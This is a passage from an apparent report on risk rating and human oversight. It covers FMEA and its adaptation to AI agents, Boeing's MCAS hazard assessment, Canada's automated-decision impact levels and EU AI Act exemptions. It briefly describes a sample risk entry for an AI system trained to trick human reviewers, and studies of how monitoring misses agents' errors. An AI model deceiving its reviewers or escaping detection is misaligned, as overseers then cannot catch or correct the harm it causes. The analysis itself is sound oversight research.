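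The change should also give teams less reason to skew the detection rating. Some temptation remains because the table still has boundaries between priorities, but a team that wants to avoid work now gains more by understating severity. That is harder to hide, since people outside the team can usually judge how bad a failure would be. A team could also avoid work by justifying its existing controls in writing, though this at least leaves an argument that somebody can check.

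SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, adopted the new method two years after the handbook. Evidence that the table makes products safer, or makes separate teams agree more often, is hard to find. Teams start from the same subjective ratings as before, which should preserve their disagreements. But the hospital teams disagreed most about detection, so giving it less weight might bring their priorities closer together, though partly by paying less attention to silent failures.

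Weighing detection last is reasonable for a car, where the worst failures kill people. It suits AI agents less well because it could rank errors that are hard to notice, such as a wrong ledger entry, too low.

The 2019 handbook also added a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, which covers faults that arise while someone is using the product. SAE International's standard includes ratings for how often these faults occur and how well monitoring would catch them. The monitoring rating is closer to the chance that someone notices an AI agent's error in time than a rating of inspection before production is. Such a rating can still depend on assumptions about the person at the controls, as it did for pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX.

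### FMEA for AI agents

Some recent work applies these ideas to AI, mostly as illustration. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry for deceptive alignment, in which training rewarded an AI system for tricking its human reviewers and the system then takes harmful actions. The entry rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, which together make the failure a top priority. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agents' failures using four criteria, including reversibility and detectability before harm occurs, but describes the ratings as illustrative, not validated.

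Language models can also draft an FMEA. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that they speed up the writing and suggest new failures, but give inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection that people need to check. A model that gave the same failure the same rating every time could still be wrong.

The most informative results come from *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted FMEA to decide which warnings about an AI agent system a person should investigate. The system processed synthetic financial documents, such as invoices and bank statements, for an audit. They prepared 120 sets of documents, planted one error in each of 100, and ran the system 220 times, including runs on clean versions of those 100 sets.

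Their scheme replaces the detection rating with exposure, meaning how widely and for how long a failure's effects spread. In the experiment, severity alone decided where each warning went:

| Severity | Warnings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 243 | A person investigates |
| Marginal | 10,210 | Software keeps track |

Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in human reviewers' work. But 220 of the 243 critical warnings arose because the simulator counted hidden system files as missing documents, and only 23 concerned the agent system's own behaviour. The smaller queue would be useful only if it contained the right cases, and the experiment gives little evidence that it did.

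The warnings looked the same in runs with planted errors as in clean runs, because the system had two basic defects that affected everything it did. It read every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The monitoring did reveal these defects, and Boston and colleagues reasonably argue for fixing them first. They expect monitoring to be able to find individual errors after that, but they have not tested this.

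The planted errors should have received a detection rating of 10. Because the scheme did not rate detection, an audit firm could have seen a short list of critical warnings and felt reassured while wrong amounts and mismatched suppliers went unnoticed. The researchers knew about these errors only because they had planted them. If a company did the same with its own agents, two teams could still disagree about whether the planted errors were realistic, but that is easier to settle than whether detection deserves a 3 or a 6.

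## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating that relied on pilots noticing

In aircraft certification, engineers rate how bad a failure would be once the pilots have responded to it. They don't rate detection separately, so a confident assumption about how pilots will respond can lower the rating. Boeing made such an assumption about a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people on board died.

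### How the category sets the amount of checking

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, which asks what would happen if each function failed or acted when it should not. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, describes four categories and what follows from each:

| Category | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Failure mode and fault tree analysis |
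|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No figure given | Not required |
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | Not generally required |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that the crew may not perform tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million | Required |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Required |

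A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The rates for major and hazardous failures come from KNKT's analysis of the crash. KNKT's account is not fully consistent, because elsewhere it describes 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with only three classes and a limit of 1 in 10 million for major failures. On the four-category scale, moving a failure from hazardous to major lets it happen 100 times as often and removes the analyses most likely to show that the lower rating was a mistake.

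### What MCAS did and how Boeing rated it

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. KNKT says MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no new simulator training.

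MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. Pilots could prevent this with two cutout switches.

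In late 2012 Boeing used a flight simulator to assess two kinds of unwanted MCAS activation. In one, MCAS moved the stabiliser by its maximum of 0.6 degrees, and in the other the stabiliser ran for three seconds. Boeing rated both as "major" in normal flight. KNKT reports a rating of "hazardous" for a wider range of conditions, including a steep, tightening turn. Because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to do a specific fault tree analysis of unwanted activation or give MCAS a second sensor.

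The rating depended on what pilots would do. KNKT reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives four seconds. The longer figure probably includes the time to recognise a failure, since the guidance on automatic flight systems allows at least one second for recognition and at least three more before the pilot acts.

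In that guidance, though, the times are minimum delays that keep test pilots from starting the recovery unrealistically early. They do not show that ordinary pilots act that fast. The House committee quotes an international review that found no studies supporting the times. It also reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) dates that test to 2012, the year of the original rating.

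Boeing's simulator tests also left out the sensor failure, because engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false reading. The pilots therefore had to deal with only the stabiliser's movement, without the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a bad sensor would also have set off.

### How much the rating depended on the pilots

KNKT estimates that a sensor failed about once per million flight hours on the MAX, assuming 250 aircraft with 2,000 hours and two sensors each. The estimate is very rough because it is based on a single failure. A rate of one per million is well within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. Across the whole 737 fleet, Boeing counted 25 stall warning activations, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, right at the hazardous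 limit.

Even the lower rate is about 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To keep crashes from this cause below one in a billion flight hours, pilots would have had to save the aircraft in at least 99 of every 100 such failures. Investigators describe three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but if crews had saved the aircraft 99% of the time, the chance of two or more crashes in three flights would have been about 0.03%.

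KNKT points out that the required probability analysis excludes human error, even though manufacturers often count on the crew to contain a failure. Nobody therefore had to estimate how reliable the crew would be. In the expected-loss formula, this omission amounts to setting d, the chance that someone notices in time, to 1.

### How the rating went stale

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing found that the MAX did not handle well near a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees nose-down in total, so two uncorrected activations could now use up the full range, compared with seven at the old limit.

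Boeing reviewed the hazard rating after the change and left it at major. It reasoned that the high-speed case was more dangerous, and the limit there had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how Boeing checked the low-speed case. According to one passage, Boeing evaluated the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator and rated the hazard minor. According to another, Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree movement.

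In either case, Boeing assumed that pilots would trim out each movement before the next began, so it treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one. That assumption mattered far more after the change, because pilots then had much less room for an incomplete correction.

Boeing also did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, which still described the weaker version of MCAS. KNKT concludes that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve the assessment, but in December 2016 it delegated this to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

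### Who knew what

Boeing engineers had raised both weaknesses in emails, parts of which the House committee published. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot noticed MCAS working against the trim switches, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third person wrote that the issue was not about safety, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

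Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 decided against a redesign, partly because other systems, such as the stall warning, would also react to a bad sensor. They apparently took those reactions as a sign that MCAS would be a small part of the problem. They did not consider that the extra alarms could hide what MCAS was doing. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage the condition with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The emails show that Boeing considered the fault and misjudged it, but not that the engineers believed the aircraft was dangerous and concealed it.

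There is more dispute over what Boeing told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing began proposing to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, arguing that it worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for any failure. The FAA agreed. Boeing maintains that it told regulators about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. KNKT confirms that Boeing briefed the FAA's flight testers. This is consistent with the specialists not knowing, because the information went to separate groups and nobody was required to put it together.

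The House committee accuses Boeing's management of a lack of transparency. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. The group was responsible for pilot training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

### What the pilots faced

When Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and it did not stop. Messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but on the MAX it worked only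 if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, then did so again more than 20 times over six minutes. The captain countered each push, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short. All 189 people on board died.

A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out that they should use the cutout switches. Their captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, which helped the crew identify the problem.

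On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew got the same stall warning and instrument disagreements, plus a general caution alert. After MCAS activated twice, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

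The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists four assumptions behind Boeing's rating in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The flights contradicted all of them:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | The crew that survived took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, and had to use the cutout switches |
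| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The pull on flight 610's column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 |
| Pilots immediately relieve the force by re-trimming | Flight 610's captain first re-trimmed after 10 seconds, and later inputs by the first officer were too short |
| Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised | Flight 610's crew never identified the right procedure, and flight 302's crew began it with the aircraft already badly out of trim |

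The response times also show that Boeing was wrong to base its assumption on how quickly pilots would react. Flight 610's captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, within the three that Boeing assumed, but he was reacting to the force on the column without knowing what caused it. Pilots who noticed the symptom within seconds still needed minutes to find the remedy, if they found it at all.

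### What the investigators concluded, and the replies

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots, and that cockpit systems show more clearly which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

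The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It called for new guidance on pilots' reaction times. It also recommended that designers remove hazards where they can, so that safety depends less on the pilot.

KNKT likewise found Boeing's assumptions incorrect, but its criticism went well beyond Boeing. The crew that survived did not report the stall warning or their use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not know about either. The engineer who installed the sensor did not record the required test values and supplied photographs of the test that turned out to show a different aircraft. These failures help explain why flight 610 took off with a bad sensor, but they do not excuse a design in which one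 bad sensor could lead to a crash.

Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* for the Associated Press. The Lion Air crew that survived gives this some support, but that crew had unusual knowledge of the sensor and still took minutes. Flight 302 crashed four months after the FAA ordered an expanded version of the procedure into the flight manual, so written instructions were evidently not enough. After the House report, Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

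The FAA told The Edge Singapore that it welcomed KNKT's recommendations. The agency's draft review after the first crash had found gaps in what Boeing told it about MCAS but no breach of the rules. The House committee takes this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them crashed twice. The inference is persuasive here because Boeing's assumptions about pilots matched the official guidance.

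### Changes to the aircraft and the law

Boeing's redesign relies less on the pilots. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. According to the House committee, the version of MCAS on Boeing's military refuelling tanker had already used at least two sensors, activated only once, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

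Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. It directs the FAA to require a safety assessment, based on realistic pilot response times, for every significant change to an existing airliner design. Manufacturers must update the assessment when they make further significant changes, and give the FAA the assumptions behind it. These requirements address the untested assumption about pilots and the outdated document.

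In August 2024 the FAA also issued a broader rule on system safety assessments, which includes requirements for faults that stay hidden until something else fails. Neither the Act nor the 2024 rule sets a response time in seconds. That is sensible because the time depends on the failure and the accompanying alarms, but it leaves much to the FAA's guidance and the quality of manufacturers' tests.

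### Testing whether someone will notice

If a manufacturer lowers a hazard rating because it expects someone to notice the failure, it should test that assumption under realistic conditions. For MCAS, this would have meant giving the simulator a false sensor reading, so that every alarm went off, and letting MCAS activate repeatedly. The pilots should have been ordinary airline crews who did not know what was coming. KNKT notes that test pilots generally know more about an aircraft's design than other pilots do, although they train to imitate an average crew. The test should have measured the time until the crew solved the problem, not just until they first pulled on the column.

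Such a test needs many crews because a short run of successes proves little, as with the Utah prescriptions. Comparing the aircraft's two existing sensors would have been far easier than proving that pilots were reliable enough to make up for relying on only one.

The same standard applies to a company that lets an AI agent post ledger entries without approval on the assumption that its accountants will notice mistakes. Showing an accountant one wrong entry and asking what is wrong would repeat the flaw in Boeing's simulator tests. The company needs to know how many wrong entries its accountants find and correct on a busy day, when nobody has told them to look.

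## Canada's impact levels for automated government decisions

Canadian federal departments rate their own decision-making software, and the rating determines whether a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, sets the rules. It covers administrative decisions, official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to issue a permit or pay a benefit. Unlike some of the European and New York rules in the next section, it also applies to software that only assists an official.

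### The four levels and their duties

Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a percentage, which places the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Impact | Reversibility and duration in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | "reversible and brief" |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" |
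| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse, and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | "irreversible and perpetual" |

The last column describes the effects that decisions at each level often have. It is not a test that a system must pass, because the percentage alone sets the level. The level then determines the department's duties, which in the 2023 text include:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
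|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of the system | Same as III |
| Explanation | A general account, published | An individual explanation of any refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
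| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The biggest change is from Level II to Level III. Software may decide "without direct human involvement" at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A revision the government proposed in 2024 keeps this division. Peer review at Level II does not substitute for human involvement in each decision, because the expert examines the system before launch, not individual cases.

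The government's documents conflict on which impact levels require an individual explanation of refusals. The slides for the 2024 revision list this duty only for Levels III and IV, while the accompanying table of text changes appears to start it at Level II.

### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions in six areas. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169:

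| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The impact area includes reversibility, duration, and effects on rights, health, income and the environment. The data area, which includes personal information and security classification, carries slightly more weight than all of these impact factors combined.

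Adding the areas together can hide a serious danger in one of them, just as averaging an AI agent's scores can. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36%, if it scored nothing elsewhere. That would put it at Level II, where no person has to be involved. A real system with such serious effects would score points in other areas too, but it would need about 25 more points to reach Level III. Level IV is even harder to reach, since full marks for impact, decision and data alone would give a system only 115 points, or 68%, which is Level III.

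The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A team that has never studied whether its decisions are reversible can therefore get a lower score than a team that has studied this and found a problem. The medical device regulators' advice to assume that software will fail has the opposite effect, and seems a better default for a tool that decides how much scrutiny a system gets.

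No area is specifically about how likely errors are to be noticed. A few questions are related, such as whether the system can explain its outputs and keeps an audit trail, but a department could score well on both even if nobody reads the explanations or the trail.

### When safeguards remove a safeguard

A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover the department's safeguards. They deal with consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

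Suppose two departments have systems with the same raw score of 93 points, or 55%, but one has a single extra point for its safeguards:

| | First department | Second department |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard points | 61 of 77 (79%) | 62 of 77 (just over 80%) |
| Deduction | None | 14 points |
| Current score | 93 (55%) | 79 (47%) |
| Level | III | II |
| Final decision | A person must make it | Software may make it |

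With the extra point, a person no longer has to make the decision. The same would happen at any raw score from 51% to about 58%. A system with a raw score from 76% to about 88% would likewise drop from Level IV to Level III, where it needs one expert reviewer instead of two and doesn't need Treasury Board approval.

The Secretariat states that carrying out the required measures "does not alter the impact level", and that only a new assessment can change it. This offers less protection than it seems to, because departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. A department could add safeguards in between and receive an impact level one lower on the second assessment.

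The deduction is defensible because the public bears the risk that remains after safeguards, and a department that gets no credit for good safeguards has less reason to build them. A human decision-maker is also not always a strong check, as the experiment with Claude Code showed, so sound data and an effective appeal process might protect people better than an official who approves everything.

But the questionnaire does not test whether one safeguard can replace another. Consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone. A privacy assessment can also earn points, although it does nothing to catch a wrong refusal. The deduction also has too large an effect. If the safeguards cut expected losses by 15%, a human decision that used to prevent $10 of loss per case would still prevent $8.50. Dropping the person would then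 be justified only if their time cost between $8.50 and $10 per case.

The international medical regulators avoid this problem by categorizing software before they count its safeguards. Canada could do the same by setting the level from the raw score. Departments with strong safeguards could still face lighter requirements, such as less frequent reassessment, as long as a person made the final decision.

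### The published assessments

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's early report, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found that only the Treasury Board itself had submitted an assessment, and it had submitted just one. *AI Governance on the Ground*, a report by the research group World Privacy Forum, found that departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). It also found that IT staff often completed the early assessments. These staff may know the software well but not how a refusal affects an applicant.

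The results cluster at the lower levels. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven assessments published between August 2021 and September 2023, all at Level II. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from the public works department, also places an AI assistant for clearing the federal pay backlog at Level II. A workload tool for employment insurance is at Level I. These nine are only part of the record, but the directive did not require a person to make the final decision in any of them.

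The deduction probably had little to do with this. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows that the employment insurance tool's raw and current scores were both 30. A Level II immigration assessment from IRCC (2023) had 52 for both, with 35 points for safeguards. A score of 52 is 31% of today's maximum, far below Level III. Either these systems carry only modest risks, or the questionnaire makes high levels hard to reach.

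The employment insurance tool shows how a low impact level can make errors less likely to be noticed. One safeguard in its assessment is that officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. But Level I did not require the department to tell clients that it used such software, so clients had less reason to ask.

IRCC told Parliament that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in the government's latest internal management review. These claims are some evidence that IRCC completed the required steps, but they don't show that outsiders checked its answers. IRCC had published more assessments than any other department, so problems are easier to find there than in departments that published none.

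Counting the missing assessments would require a full list of systems, which the government has only begun to compile. According to the OECD, officials assembled an early version of its first AI register from published assessments, information requests, answers to Parliament and other sources. A system missing from all of these sources would not appear in the register.

The questionnaire would also be easy to game. An earlier online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invited users to run it as many times as they needed and stored the answers only on their own computers. Rerunning it is sensible during design, but it also lets a team learn which answers would lower the level and leaves no record of earlier attempts. Nothing in the published scores suggests that departments did this. Since departments must publish their final answers, an investigator could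 look for safeguard scores bunched just above 80%.

### Systems outside the directive

The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorization system as exempt because it is older. That system approves some applications without human involvement, so one of the department's most autonomous tools has no assessment. Its decisions may well be low-risk, but the department would need an assessment to establish that.

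Four of IRCC's tools for assigning applications to officers, including one for study permits, also have no assessment. IRCC says an assessment is unnecessary for tools that neither make nor recommend a decision about a client. The government interprets the directive more broadly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that assist an officer at any point in the process, and the government's 2024 slides include systems that only present relevant information or classify cases.

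Whether the four tools are exempt therefore depends on how they assign applications. A tool that sends some files to a queue for difficult cases is in effect assessing the applicants, while one that only spreads files evenly among officers is not. IRCC says only that the tools use "file properties", which could describe either method.

Another IRCC tool gathers application information into one spreadsheet to save officers time. IRCC describes the tool's assessment as "in progress", though the tool appears to be in use already. The assessment is late if IRCC built the tool after April 2020; otherwise, the department is doing more than the directive requires.

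### Sorting visa applications

The best-documented case is IRCC's system for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the system began in 2018 as a pilot for online applications from China. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), recorded as published on 21 January 2022, rated it level II. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

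The assessment therefore preceded the expansion but came more than three years after the software began affecting applicants. This did not necessarily breach the directive, because the pilot predated it. The National Research Council's peer review, written in 2018, also predates the directive, and IRCC acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

The system first picks out simple applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years (IRCC, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). It automatically approves these applicants' eligibility, and an officer then checks their admissibility, which covers bars to entry such as a criminal record. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess them in full.

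IRCC emphasises that officers make the final decision on every application, that only an officer can refuse one, and that the system never recommends a refusal. This protects applicants, because the software's automatic decisions can only help them. Having an officer decide every application also goes further than Level II requires, so IRCC could remove officers from routine approvals without breaking the rule on human involvement, provided it updated the assessment first.

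The phrase "final decision" nevertheless suggests more human judgement than the process contains. In a routine case, the software decides eligibility, leaving the officer to decide admissibility. If the software wrongly finds someone eligible, the officer has no obvious reason to recheck this, and the applicant is unlikely to complain. If it wrongly sends an applicant to the queue for complex cases, the applicant may notice a delay but can't tell that software caused it. The label could also make the officer more suspicious, even though the system has recommended nothing.

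Critics see the stakes as higher than Level II implies. In an article republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum notes that immigration systems can affect whether people may work and whether families must live apart. IRCC also gave Level II to a system for applicants who are spouses or partners of people in Canada. A later approval can reverse a wrong refusal, but it cannot undo a year the couple spent apart. The questionnaire should therefore measure whether the harm can be undone, not just whether the department can change its decision.

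The article also describes an immigration lawyer whose main public source on these systems is the published assessments, which makes them valuable even when their scores are doubtful. However, in the 2023 assessment that scored 52, IRCC says it may keep the system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Secrecy makes it harder for applicants to cheat, but it also makes it harder for a lawyer to spot a bad rule.

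### The 2025 revision

The government reviews the directive about every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the directive's scope and the timing of published assessments as problems. The fourth review led to new wording in June 2025, according to government slides on the website of NAPPO, a plant protection organisation.

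The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives the government's reasons for the changes it put out for consultation:

| Proposed change | Government's reason |
|---|---|
| A senior official approves each assessment and, before launch, a summary of how the system complies | To increase and verify compliance |
| Clients get notice at Level I as well | To strengthen transparency and accountability |
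| Departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where people overrode the system, and act on them | To document failures and correct them |
| Publication in a journal no longer counts as peer review | A journal is unlikely to check the full range of technical and ethical issues |
| Parliamentary watchdogs, such as the Auditor General, lose their exemption | To cover more organisations |
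| Departments no longer have to release their source code | The government had dropped this requirement for its other software |

The current questionnaire page reflects at least some of these changes, since it includes an instruction for departments to approve their updated assessments and refers to a second reporting requirement. The questionnaire has also grown from 51 risk questions and 34 safeguard questions. One proposed question asks how badly people would be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, which should draw attention to errors that produce no complaint.

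Notice at Level I would help people such as the employment insurance clients, who need to know about the software before they can question it. Ending the release of source code would make the software harder to question, since outsiders would have less to examine.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also strengthens the human role at Levels III and IV. Under the 2023 text, an official who approved every output without checking it would still have made the final decision. The proposed text adds that people must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, but it sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. The record of overrides would provide some evidence of how well they do this, but a low number would be hard to interpret unless the department also tested its officials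 with planted errors.

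## European and New York rules that ask how much the software decides

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision once the stakes are high enough. The European Union's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools instead lower or remove a company's duties if its software only assists a person. Under both laws, the company is the first to judge whether its software qualifies.

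### How a system leaves Europe's high-risk tier

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act either because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including hiring, education, public benefits and policing. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation, human oversight and other matters.

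Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that developed the system, take an Annex III system out of the tier if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples here come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026):

| Condition | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
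| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Checking officials' completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
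| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

All four conditions rest on the reasoning that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but it also explains that they involve no separate assessment of how much harm the system could do. Once a use is on the list, the test therefore covers only how much the system influences the decision. Nobody has to consider whether a wrong result could be reversed or would be noticed.

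An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement about them. The rule protects employees as well as applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, software looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions, which could meet the third condition. It is still high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

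The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

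A successful claim removes the high-risk duties of both the provider and the organisation using the system, including the duty to provide for human oversight. A provider can therefore avoid that duty by wrongly describing its software as a mere aid.

### One hiring tool, described twice

Suppose a company buys software to process 400 applications for a job. The vendor could describe the software as ranking applicants by suitability or as preparing application files for a recruiter.

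| Question | "Ranks applicants" | "Prepares files" |
|---|---|---|
| Does Annex III list the use? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Probably, since it analyses applications |
| Does it meet a condition? | No, because it judges each applicant | Yes, if it only converts file formats and sorts degrees into standard categories |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, it uses personal data to judge their suitability | No, if it makes no judgement about them |
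| Does it help that a recruiter makes the final decision? | No | Only as evidence that the task is preparatory |
| Result | High-risk | Outside the tier, once the provider has documented and registered it |

The lower classification is reasonable if the software does less. The vendor would be gaming the rules if it changed only the description and the software still listed the best matches first. A recruiter with time to read 40 files would never see the other 360, so the order would largely decide the outcome. The recruiter might notice a weak applicant ranked tenth, but could not notice that a strong one had been ranked 300th because that file would go unread.

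The European Commission treats analysis that affects who reaches the next stage as filtering, whatever the vendor calls it, and counts competence profiles that determine the shortlist as high-risk. It puts a background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk in the same category because, although a person formally reviews the results, the labels heavily influence who advances in practice.

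A small change in function can also change how software is classified. Software that writes a job advertisement from qualifications chosen by a recruiter performs a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it helps determine who can get the job. Neither version makes a hiring decision, and a recruiter could approve the text in both cases.

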